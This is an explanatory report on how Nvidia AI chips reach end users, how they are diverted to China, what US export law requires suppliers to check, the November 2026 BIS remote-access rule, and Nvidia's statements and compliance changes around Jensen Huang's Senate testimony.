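# AI chip suppliers' due-diligence claims and what governments have found about diversion

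## How do AI chips reach their users, and what is diversion?

AI chips are processors designed to do the many parallel calculations needed to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced ones. Since 2022 the US government has required a licence to send the more powerful chips to China, mainly out of concern that they would help the Chinese military. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these limits, which are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

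The companies that make and sell the hardware (suppliers) say they carry out due diligence, which means checking a buyer's identity, ownership, business and intended use. Some of the hardware has still reached China without a licence. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee under oath on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

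Diversion is the movement of a controlled product to a place, user or use that the export rules do not allow without a licence. Smuggling is deliberate diversion by deceit, such as using false papers or naming a false end user. A reseller who misreads the rules and ships servers to a forbidden customer has diverted them without smuggling them. The end user is the organisation that finally runs the hardware, which may not be the one that pays for it.

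### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs data-centre processors such as the H100 but owns no chip factory. According to its *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, Nvidia hires foundries (TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea) to make the silicon wafers, buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and pays contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron to assemble, test and package the processors. These manufacturers know very little about who will use the chips, because their customer is Nvidia. A foundry worries instead about whether the company that ordered a design is acting for someone whom the rules bar.

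Nvidia then sells the chip, usually to a company that builds or distributes computers. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026), Huang told the senators that computer makers combine Nvidia's chips with other companies' components and supply finished systems to data centres and cloud providers. In its accounts, Nvidia calls the computer makers and distributors "direct customers" and the cloud companies, businesses and public bodies that buy from them "indirect customers".

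Nvidia knows less about its indirect customers than its direct ones. It knows a direct customer's name, billing address, delivery address and order. It estimates revenue from indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data, and warns that the true figures may differ. For the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, it estimated that one indirect customer accounted for at least 10% of its revenue, or more than $13 billion.

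Nvidia knows something about who uses its chips beyond the first sale. Its engineers help cloud companies plan their systems before they buy, and they work with some businesses on fitting AI models to their needs. Nvidia probably learns a good deal this way about large or technically demanding users, but much less about a buyer who orders standard servers through a reseller. First sales are also easier to check than later ones because a few companies account for so much of them. In fiscal 2026, two direct customers made up 22% and 14% of Nvidia's revenue, as The Energy Mag reported in *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Much of the diversion risk lies further down the supply chain, among buyers Nvidia did not choose.

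The next seller is the server maker, a company such as Supermicro or Dell that builds the chips into complete computers. It knows who ordered the machines, their stated destination and which end user the buyer has named. It can also record every machine's serial number. If it installs or repairs the servers, it may learn where they are months later, and a repair request from an unexpected country would be a useful clue to possible diversion. It cannot tell from its own paperwork whether the named end user exists as described or will keep the machines.

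Server makers often sell to data centres through a distributor or reseller, and sometimes through several. Each one knows its own buyer and passes a statement about that buyer back up the chain. The companies above it mostly have only that statement, so if one reseller lies, all of their files can still look complete.

The data-centre operator houses the machines and knows exactly where they are. It may use them itself or rent them out by the hour. If it rents them out, it is still the end user because it runs the hardware, but its customers do the computing remotely. The operator sees a customer's account, payment and some network traffic, but may not know whom the customer is working for.

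Huang told the senators that this supply chain was "complicated and vast" and had "sources of leakages". Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, an opinion article in Fortune, argues that Nvidia's business model never required it to know where its chips ended up. Both descriptions seem fair but incomplete. Selling through other companies limits what a chip designer can see, but the limit is partly a commercial choice, because a designer can make information about the final buyer a condition of sale and build monitoring into its products. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written evidence to the committee, said that Nvidia had developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

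### Which chips the controls cover

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the A100 and H100, then its leading AI processors, and in October 2022 BIS put similar performance limits into general rules. Nvidia responded with reduced versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800. New rules in October 2023 restricted those too, along with several less powerful chips and a gaming card, the RTX 4090, and extended the licence requirement to other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Nvidia then sold China the H20, which it had designed to fit the revised limits, until the government required a licence for that as well. Nvidia (2025) reported that it was notified on 9 April 2025 and put the cost in unsold stock and purchase commitments at $4.5 billion. The government began to relax its policy in August 2025, when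 it licensed some H20 sales to certain Chinese customers, which brought in about $60 million. That December President Trump announced plans to allow sales of the H200, Nvidia's second most advanced AI chip, in return for a 25% payment, according to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025). A licence for small quantities followed in February 2026. It requires the chips to be inspected in the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff on arrival. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported that it had made no sales under that licence and did not know whether China would let the chips in. A further US rule followed in November 2026.

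The model and the date of arrival both matter in judging whether Nvidia chips reported in a Chinese data centre got there lawfully. Nvidia billed $17.1 billion to customers in China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2025, and chips below the limits needed no licence. For chips above the limits, Nvidia stated in February 2025 that it had received no licences for China and understood that its partners and customers had received none either. If that is right, a restricted Nvidia chip in China at that date had either arrived before the relevant control took effect or arrived unlawfully. From August 2025 onwards, an H20 could also have arrived through a licensed sale.

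### Four routes to Chinese users

Public discussion tends to treat as one the different ways Chinese organisations obtain computing power from American chips. At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, spoke of smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access as ways to "evade or outright violate" the controls, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Evading a rule is legally different from violating it. The table shows the legal position of each route for chips above the performance limits, under the licence requirements Nvidia described in its two annual reports.

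| Route | Where the chip ends up | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling into China | China | No |
| Sale to a Chinese-owned company elsewhere | Outside China | Not without a licence, since October 2023 |
| Remote use by a Chinese customer | Outside China, in someone else's data centre | Often yes; it depends on the operator, the original sale and the use |
| Licensed sale to China | China | Yes, within the terms of the licence |

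Smuggling typically relies on a false end user. A company in a third country orders servers, declares that it will run them itself, takes delivery and sends them on. The people who arrange this break the law, but whether the seller does too depends largely on what the seller knew.

Whether a sale of restricted chips outside China needs a licence depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm needs a licence even if the servers never leave Malaysia. Before October 2023 the general rules were based on the chips' destination, so the same sale would usually have been lawful without one. The headquarters rule relies on the seller's information about who owns the buyer, and a buyer can hide its owners behind nominee shareholders. The rule also does not cover a company that has no Chinese parent but earns all its income from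 Chinese customers.

Remote use is the hardest of the four to classify. The licence requirements in Nvidia's reports apply when a chip is exported to a place or a party, and a Chinese developer who rents time on servers in Malaysia receives no chip. If the operator has no Chinese parent and told the truth when it bought the hardware, the rental does not breach those requirements. It may breach them if the operator is a front for a Chinese company or lied to the seller about who would run the machines. Separate US restrictions on support for weapons programmes and military intelligence can also make a particular use unlawful. Scott called remote access from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand unacceptable, which is a coherent policy view because the developer gets much the same computing either way, but rented capacity should not be counted as smuggled chips.

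Chips sold lawfully under a licence can still be diverted. The H20 and H200 licences cover particular Chinese customers, and Nvidia says that licences may carry conditions on installation, maintenance and use. A licensed buyer that passed its chips to another Chinese company could be diverting them, even if they never left China.

### The Singapore figures

People often cite Nvidia's billings to Singapore as a sign of diversion. In fiscal 2025 Nvidia billed customers there $23,684 million, or 18% of its total revenue of $130,497 million. In a note to these figures in its accounts, the company said that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing and that shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue.

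Nvidia's deliveries to Singapore were worth at most about $2.6 billion, or 2% of its $130.5 billion revenue. Even if Nvidia billed all of those deliveries to Singapore addresses, at least $21 billion of the $23.7 billion it billed there, or 89%, was for products it delivered elsewhere. Its Singapore billings had grown quickly, from $2.3 billion (8% of revenue) in fiscal 2023 and $6.8 billion (11%) in fiscal 2024.

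None of this is evidence that the chips went to China, because a billing address only identifies where a customer receives its invoices. An American cloud company that pays for its Asian data centres through a Singapore office adds to the Singapore figure, and so does a front company that intends to send servers to Shenzhen. The accounts do not distinguish between them. After giving the Singapore figures, Caro says that some of those products turned out to be going to China, which may be true but cannot be shown from the billing data.

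The figures show that outsiders can learn little from revenue by country. Nvidia knows somewhat more, because it needed records of where it shipped to calculate the 2%. But its first delivery may go to a server factory, and the finished servers then ship under another company's paperwork. To find diversion within the $21 billion, an investigator would need shipping records from the server makers and resellers, and then an end-use check, in which government officers visit the site to confirm that the machines are there. Nvidia has since switched to reporting revenue by the location of a customer's headquarters, according to Caro. Readers can learn more about ownership from this method, but no more about where the chips are.

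### How much weight government evidence can bear

Claims about diversion come from courts, agencies, Congress and the press, and some have been tested much more thoroughly than others. The list below ranks them roughly from strongest to weakest.

1. A conviction. Either a jury or judge found the facts proven beyond reasonable doubt, or the defendant admitted them in a guilty plea. Most convictions concern a few people and particular shipments, so they establish that diversion happened without establishing how common it is.
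2. A criminal charge. Prosecutors set out specific dates, goods and messages that they expect to have to prove. A grand jury needs only probable cause to indict, however, and it does not hear a full defence. People facing charges are not proven guilty.
3. A statement by an agency such as BIS. The agency can demand records and inspect sites, and it answers publicly for what it says. It seldom publishes the underlying evidence.
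4. Sworn testimony. Knowingly lying is a crime, but a witness can be mistaken, and much depends on what the witness saw at first hand and stands to gain. Huang's acknowledgement that smuggling occurs ran against Nvidia's interest, so it deserves more weight than his assurance that Nvidia complied. Testimony from someone with direct knowledge can be worth more than a brief agency statement.
5. A summary by a congressional committee. Staff choose what to include from documents and interviews, usually in support of a political argument. Any original documents that they publish alongside it may be much stronger than the summary. A senator's opening remarks are weaker still; Scott referred to "troubling reports", which is second-hand.
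6. Unnamed officials in the press. Reporters may have checked the account carefully, but a reader cannot judge the official's access or motives.

The ranking applies only to the fact each source addresses. If a court convicts a reseller of lying to a server maker about the end user, it has firmly established the lie, but it has not decided whether the server maker should have detected it.

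## What does US law require a supplier to check?

US export law bans certain sales but mostly leaves suppliers to work out how to avoid them. A supplier must get any licence the rules require, and it must not deal in goods it knows someone has diverted or is about to divert. For most sellers, no rule lists the documents to collect or the sites to visit before a sale. BIS gives advice on those steps, and a supplier that ignores the advice may struggle to argue later that it did not know what its customer was doing.

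### What counts as knowledge

Under section 772.1 of the EAR, a person knows a fact if they are certain of it or have "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", wording that BIS quoted in a 2004 rule proposal. Investigators can infer that awareness if the person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning more.

If a buyer tells a salesperson that its servers will go to Shenzhen, the salesperson has actual knowledge. If the buyer says the servers will stay in Malaysia but wants them delivered to a freight warehouse and refuses installation, the salesperson may be aware of a high probability of diversion. A manager who then tells the salesperson to stop asking questions is deliberately avoiding facts, which BIS can use as evidence of knowledge.

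The definition does not quantify "high probability". In 2004 BIS proposed replacing that phrase and adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would have brought the test closer to ordinary negligence. Neither change appears in the definition that NYU's compliance and enforcement blog later quoted. A seller who carelessly misses a warning sign therefore does not have knowledge for that reason alone. In practice, carelessness can be hard to distinguish from knowledge, because investigators judge a company's state of mind largely from its files, and each warning they find there makes ignorance less believable.

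According to the same blog, the high-probability standard has been in the EAR since 1996 and in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials, since 1988. Prosecutors use it in bribery cases against companies that pay bribes through agents, a problem similar to selling through a reseller. BIS was slower to rely on it. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson 2025) describes a July 2025 settlement with an exporter of chip-design software as an escalation, because BIS based the case on what the company had "reason to know" as well as what it actually knew.

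### Civil and criminal liability

Part 764 of the EAR, which BIS publishes as *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, lists the violations. They differ in what the government must show about the supplier's state of mind.

| Violation | Example | State of mind in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a licence requirement, § 764.2(a) | Shipping a restricted server without the licence it needs | None stated |
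| Causing, aiding or permitting a violation, § 764.2(b) | Helping a reseller to make an unlicensed shipment | None stated |
| Dealing in goods with knowledge of a violation, § 764.2(e) | Repairing a server known to have been smuggled | Knowledge, including awareness of a high probability |
| Evasion, § 764.2(h) | Splitting an order to get round the rules | Intent to evade |
| Criminal offence, § 764.3(b) | Knowingly arranging an unlawful export | Wilfulness |

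Lawyers say civil liability needs no intent because of the rule in the first row. If a clerk misreads a specification and the company ships a restricted server without the necessary licence, the company has broken that rule, and BIS can impose a civil penalty or bar it from exporting. A criminal case requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful.

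A supplier is not automatically liable whenever its products turn up in China. Some licence requirements apply only if the exporter has knowledge of a particular use. If a server maker lawfully ships to a reseller that then sends the machines to China without a licence, the reseller has made the unlicensed export. BIS could try to argue that the server maker "caused" that export, since § 764.2(b) mentions no state of mind, but that argument looks difficult to make against a seller whom the reseller deceived. The more natural charge is dealing in the machines with knowledge of a violation.

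That ban covers buying, selling, storing, transporting, financing, forwarding and servicing an item, as well as negotiating to do any of these, once a person knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with the item. A supplier that made a lawful sale can therefore break the law later by repairing the same machine, if it has since learned of a violation involving it. The EAR repeat the ban as General Prohibition Ten, and according to BIS's *Part 764* it also binds people outside the United States. The statute behind the EAR, reproduced in Justia's *Sec. 4819*, uses almost the same words.

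### Red flags and the duty to ask

BIS explains how sellers should apply the knowledge standard in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, Supplement No. 3 to Part 732. A seller should first look for red flags. If it sees none, it may rely on what the customer has said and has "no affirmative duty" to verify it, unless another rule expressly requires a check. If there is a red flag, the seller has to ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination, and then reassess all the information. If doubts remain, it should drop the sale or take the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application, and wait.

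Several of the listed red flags could easily arise in a sale of AI servers:

- The customer has little or no business background.
- The product does not suit the customer's business. BIS's example is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers.
- The customer turns down routine installation, training or maintenance.
- The final destination is a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for others.
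- The buyer is evasive about whether the product is for domestic use or re-export.
- The customer offers cash for something very expensive that buyers would normally finance.

BIS has added other red flags for advanced technology. One is an order whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain, particularly for products such as advanced computing items, where the seller would typically know. Another is a new customer that shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign parties that face special licence requirements. A third is a request to service equipment when there are signs that nobody obtained the licence the equipment needed.

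BIS states that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR". Failing to follow one of its steps is not in itself a violation. However, a seller that proceeds despite an unexplained red flag risks being found to have had "knowledge" in the legal sense, which can make the sale unlawful. BIS describes industry as a "front line of defense" and says that it wants to minimise the burden on exporters. A single compulsory checklist would also be hard to write because the rules cover products as different as lasers and AI servers.

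This arrangement gives suppliers considerable discretion. A company that says it complied with export law may mean only that it obtained the licences it needed and saw no unresolved red flags, and it could truthfully say this after doing very few checks.

BIS warns companies not to "self-blind", or keep themselves ignorant, for example by instructing sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where a product will go. Deliberately avoiding bad information does not protect a company and would usually count against it in an enforcement case. An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, so a salesperson's private messages with a buyer may matter even if the compliance department never saw them.

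The warning against self-blinding still leaves a gap, because it concerns information that reaches a company "in the normal course of business", and a company that sells through distributors may receive little about the final user. Caro makes a similar point in arguing that Nvidia's business model never required it to know where its chips went. Whether that amounts to self-blinding is debatable. The red flag about uncertain owners and users narrows the gap for AI hardware, because a seller that cannot say who will use a large order of AI servers already has a red flag to resolve.

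In May 2025 BIS issued guidance specifically on the diversion of advanced chips, with its own red flags and recommended checks. Carlson groups it with BIS guidance from July and October 2024, and argues that all three foreshadowed the agency's greater use of the high-probability standard. The May 2025 guidance is also advice, but a large supplier would find it hard to say after its release that it was unaware of the problem. For AI servers, the most informative checks are probably on who ultimately owns the buyer, when the buyer was set up, and whether its data centre has enough power, cooling and space for the machines. The data-centre check is especially useful because a buyer can fake a letter more easily than a data centre.

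### Where checks are compulsory

Foundries and the contractors that package and test chips face firmer rules. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), adopted that January, requires them to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre processors unless they can show otherwise by one of the permitted routes. Server makers have no equivalent presumption when deciding whether to trust a new cloud company.

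A licence can also make checks compulsory for a particular sale. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) includes customer checks and third-party testing among the criteria for licensing sales of H200-class chips to China, so an exporter that has not done them has a weak application.

Ownership checks may soon become stricter as well. A rule that BIS wrote in September 2025 would extend Entity List restrictions to certain companies that listed parties own. It would also add a red flag for sellers that know a foreign company has a listed owner. They would have "an affirmative duty" to find out how large the stake is, and if they could not, they would have to apply for any licence required. BIS has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

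### The November 2026 rule

On 19 November 2026 BIS published an interim final rule on advanced chips and remote access to them. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Comments on this one are due by 19 January 2027, and BIS may still revise it. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the rule.

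Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips, and servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there, and the Commerce Secretary can add others, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even to customers with an excellent record and no connection to China.

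Businesses are exempt if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can still equip its own data centre in Singapore without a licence under this part of the rule, provided that the exporter meets reporting requirements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the exception as covering the ultimate consignee (the final recipient of the goods) or the end user. An American company that buys servers on behalf of a Malaysian one may therefore not qualify simply because it paid the bill. The exception also gives smugglers a new reason to invent an American parent company, so sellers will need to check buyers' claims about their parent companies.

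The other main change concerns rented computing power. BIS concluded in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein. Exporters now need a licence if they have knowledge that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives access to a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

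BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s. Operators must add together the totals for data centres that they have linked to work as one.

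A data centre can come under this control after the original sale. If an operator buys chips for local customers and later starts renting more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies, it needs a licence for the change. Operators that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one. The American exception does not appear to apply here, since it covers the licence requirement for the five countries. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable", so there may be disputes about deals made before the rule.

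In its summary of the rule, BIS says exporters, overseas foundries and data-centre operators must carry out "robust due diligence" on customers and look for any Chinese ownership or control. This is stronger language than the older guidance. But the data-centre licence requirement still depends on knowledge, and it is unclear whether BIS could penalise an exporter for poor checks alone if no prohibited use followed.

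The older licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers still applies both inside and outside the five countries. Companies began to ask whether it was still in force after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for licensing chips worldwide. The Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement to a different part of the EAR, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the requirement was still in force.

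The date of a shipment therefore matters in any accusation of diversion. Prosecutors in one Los Angeles case said that shipments to Malaysia and Singapore did not require licences when they left the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). A seller that shipped to a genuine Malaysian company before 19 November 2026 may have needed no licence, and its liability for later diversion would depend mainly on what it knew.

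### An invented example

Lintang Cloud, an imaginary company in Malaysia, is eight months old and has earned $300,000. Its only registered shareholder is a holding company in the British Virgin Islands. In September 2026, Lintang Cloud asks an American server maker for 300 servers, each with eight restricted chips, at a total price of $90 million.

The server maker faces at least two red flags: a customer with almost no business background and an order whose ultimate owner is uncertain. The mismatch between the company's size and the order's is arguably a third. The server maker therefore has a duty to ask about the end use, end user and destination. BIS's test is whether the answers explain or justify the red flags. BIS doesn't list which documents are sufficient, so the right-hand column below is a judgement about what a careful seller could reasonably accept.

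| Question | Answer that leaves the doubt open | Answer that would probably resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Who ultimately owns Lintang, and where is the parent's headquarters? | A signed letter promising that there is no Chinese owner | Ownership records that lead to named people or companies, checked with an independent source |
| How will it pay $90 million? | Transfers from an unrelated trading company | A loan agreement that the bank confirms directly |
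| Where will the servers run? | A freight forwarder's warehouse | A lease that the landlord confirms, for a hall with enough power and cooling |
| Who will use them? | Unnamed "AI customers" | Contracts with named customers whose headquarters the seller has checked |

A supplier can easily check whether the site has enough power. If each server draws 10 kilowatts, Lintang needs 3 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the lease is for an ordinary office, the supplier would know that the servers could not run at the address given.

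A signed promise from the buyer is weak evidence because a smuggler would sign it too. The exporter in the July 2025 settlement had collected a letter of assurance and end-use certificates. Mondaq's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action*, a legal commentary on the case, concludes that such self-certifications cannot outweigh red flags unless the seller also does due diligence proportionate to the risk.

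Suppose Lintang answers every question well and the server maker ships. If Lintang has deceived it with excellent forgeries and sends the machines to China, Lintang has smuggled them, and the server maker has a good argument that it lacked knowledge. Now suppose Lintang refuses to name its owner and the server maker ships anyway. If the owner turns out to be a Chinese company, the sale needed a licence and the server maker had clear warning of the problem. If the owner turns out to be a Malaysian family that values its privacy and the servers stay where they should, the server maker took a serious risk, but there was no underlying violation for it to have known about.

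A supplier's obligations can change partway through an order. Suppose 100 servers have arrived when a Lintang employee messages the salesperson that they are now in Shenzhen. The server maker can no longer repair those machines or arrange finance for them, because it would be dealing in goods with knowledge of a violation. It would also find it hard to defend shipping the other 200 unless it had good evidence that the message was false. If it had told the US government that Lintang would be the end user, it would have to correct that statement in writing. The EAR do not generally require a company to report someone else's violation, although BIS encourages it to.

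If Lintang placed the same order in December 2026, the server maker would need a licence even if all the answers were perfect, because Malaysia is one of the five countries and Lintang is not American. It would also have to consider Lintang's customers. If the 2,400 chips in the order were H100s, renting just under a third of them to Chinese companies would cross the new threshold. In September, remote use would not have required a licence merely because the customers were Chinese, but an entirely Chinese customer list should have prompted more questions about who really controlled Lintang.

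### Does a chip designer answer for a server maker's resale?

A chip designer is not generally responsible for a server maker's resale. The company that exports the server must get the licence, and it is the one that sees the buyer's order. If a designer sold chips to a reputable server maker and there were no warning signs, it did not break the law just because a later buyer smuggled them.

The designer risks liability if it knows of a violation and keeps supplying or servicing the products involved, or if it helps cause the violation, even if it has no contract with the smuggler. If an Nvidia engineer advised a cloud company on its installation and learned that the machines were going to China, BIS could attribute that knowledge to Nvidia even though a server maker had made the sale. Closer contact with end users makes diversion easier to detect, but it also gives designers more knowledge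 they may have to answer for, so the law gives them some reason to avoid it. BIS's warning against self-blinding limits how far a designer can deliberately avoid such knowledge, but it does not clearly require the designer to trace every chip through every resale.

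## What do suppliers say about their own checks?

US law leaves most of the checking to the supplier's judgement, so outsiders depend heavily on what suppliers say they do. Nvidia's statements are the most important to examine, because the current allegations mainly concern its chips and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has had to defend the company's record under oath. In December 2026, his statements about diversion were very different from those he had made in May 2025.

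### From "no evidence" to "computers are being smuggled"

On 17 May 2025 Huang told Bloomberg News in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He said that Nvidia's hardware was too large to smuggle easily and that its customers knew the rules and monitored themselves, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025). The newest systems combined up to 72 AI chips with 36 other processors, and Fortune reported Huang as saying that a Grace Blackwell system weighed nearly two tons. His claim, if true, weakened the case for the AI Diffusion Rule, which President Trump had recently decided to cancel. The Biden administration had designed the rule partly to stop chips sold to other countries from going on to China.

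The machines' weight makes it implausible that couriers carry them in suitcases, but it doesn't prevent smuggling by freight. A company that has named a false end user can receive a two-ton system and ship it on like any other heavy machine. The argument about weight also covered only the newest products. A standard server with eight H100 chips weighs roughly 130 kilograms, and the H100 had needed a licence for China since 2022. Self-monitoring works only when customers want to obey the rules, so it doesn't stop smugglers.

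In March 2026, prosecutors charged people connected to the server maker Supermicro, including one of its co-founders, with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI servers into China. The charges are not proven. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, then quoted two of Huang's 2025 remarks in a letter, according to a news report posted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Huang made both remarks while Nvidia was seeking licences to sell chips to China, so he had a commercial reason to play down diversion.

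In June Warren asked Huang to testify about export compliance before the Senate Banking Committee. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales* reports that he declined and offered lawmakers a visit to Nvidia's headquarters instead. Warren also wrote to the audit committee of Nvidia's board to ask whether it regarded alleged diversion as a material risk, whether it had reviewed the company's export compliance since the Supermicro indictment, and whether it had carried out any independent evaluation of the compliance programmes (Quartz, 2026). The last question was the most useful because an outside evaluation would give the public an assessment that didn't come from Nvidia.

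In a press release about new compliance measures on 30 November 2026, Nvidia still referred only to "the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". Three days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, in answer to its chairman, that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. In his written statement he had said only that no company could stop smuggling alone, which implies that smuggling exists but doesn't say that Nvidia's products are involved.

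At the Senate Banking Committee hearing, Warren accused Huang of misleading investors and the public. "It was not a lie," Huang replied, according to Mollman. He added that he believed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer at the centre of the allegations, had not diverted chips to China. In *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, Bell (2026) quotes him as saying, "I made statements that were truthful."

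That reply is much narrower than the original claim. In Taipei, Huang had spoken about "any" diversion, and a belief about one customer cannot show that the general statement was true. He may still have been truthful, in that he may have known of no evidence at the time. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) describes the admission as something he "now believes", which suggests a change of mind, but his written statement doesn't date the change. The date matters because Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, only weeks after the Taipei interview, following inspections that had raised concerns.

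### Who does the checking at Nvidia?

Huang wrote that Nvidia's legal and finance departments include a global export-controls team whose members "evaluate potential sales, conduct due diligence, and identify red flags". He did not say how many people are on the team, how they decide which sales to examine, or whether they can stop a sale that the sales department wants.

Most of the other arrangements he described were only weeks old. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's board set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, made up of directors Suzanne Nora Johnson (its chair), Stephen C. Neal and John O. Dabiri. It is to meet at least quarterly, sometimes without management, and to hire outside experts in law, national security and trade compliance. Nvidia said its existing national security and trade compliance teams would report directly to the committee, and to interim chief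 executive Colette Kress on day-to-day operations.

Nvidia had an interim chief executive because Huang had resigned earlier that month, amid a scandal over his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies the suspicion, and Huang says that he never gave her confidential information. The board reinstated him on 23 November. A week later Nvidia announced three senior posts, all reporting to him:

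- A chief compliance officer, who will oversee compliance across the company, including export controls, and will also report to the board.
- A vice-president of global intelligence and national security, who will lead a team of people with government experience and deal with the intelligence agencies.
- A chief security officer. Huang told the Senate that he was "elevating" this existing post so that its holder would report to him.

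According to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026), Nvidia originally planned for the compliance chief to report through a committee. The company did not respond when Reuters asked why all three posts now reported to Huang. Adrian Balfour, who runs the advisory firm Envorso, said it was normal for a compliance officer to report to both the chief executive and the board. He said the important question was which of them could hire and fire the officer and set the officer's pay.

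Balfour's test is good, and it matters more at Nvidia than at most companies because a compliance chief there may have to review past sales to a customer whose executive had a personal relationship with Jensen Huang, the chief executive. An officer whom Huang could dismiss would be badly placed to do that, even if Huang never interfered. The board could largely solve the problem by reserving those decisions for the oversight committee.

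The compliance post was also still empty when Huang cited it in his testimony. According to *Nvidia hires Russell Reynolds to find its first chief compliance officer* (Constantin, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 7 December that Nvidia had hired Russell Reynolds, a search firm, to fill the post. No one person had headed compliance at Nvidia before; Huang and other managers had overseen risk. A governance recruiter told Bloomberg that candidates might doubt whether the job would carry real authority.

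Nvidia's new posts and committee cannot support claims about sales made before they existed, which include most of the disputed sales. But none of this proves that Nvidia's earlier checks were poor, since a company can screen customers well without a chief compliance officer.

### What a screening programme consists of

Suppliers tend to describe their programmes in general terms such as "due diligence", which can cover anything from a name search that takes seconds to an engineer counting servers in a data centre. The usual steps are below, in the order a buyer would meet them.

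In list screening, the supplier compares the names of the buyer, its managers and the delivery company with government lists, such as the US Entity List. Software does most of this, and staff review the possible matches. Screening is cheap enough to apply to every order, but it will not catch a company founded last month to place a single order, because no government has had time to list it.

**Ownership checks.** Staff trace who controls the buyer and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. Public company registers help, but many name only the registered shareholder, who may be a nominee.

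In a signed end-user certificate, the buyer names the organisation that will run the hardware, the address and the purpose, and usually promises not to re-export the hardware. The certificate gives the supplier specific claims to check, and a false certificate makes it easier to prosecute the buyer.

**Site visits.** A supplier can visit a data centre before a sale to check that it is real, or afterwards to check that the machines are there. Nvidia says that it will "continue conducting post-shipment verifications at customer sites". A supplier's visit is weaker than an end-use check by government officers, because the supplier has only the access that the customer or the contract allows. Mollman reported that Huang told the Senate Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia look at some of its boxes; Nvidia responded by ending sales to the company.

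A supplier's **no-sell list** names customers that it refuses to supply, and can be stricter than any government list. At the December hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on such a list. Huang answered that the reason was "not because of ownership", according to the edited transcript *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). Being on the list therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the supplier has concluded the customer broke the law. A no-sell list is less useful if server makers and distributors don't know about it, because a customer that Nvidia refuses can buy the same chips from them.

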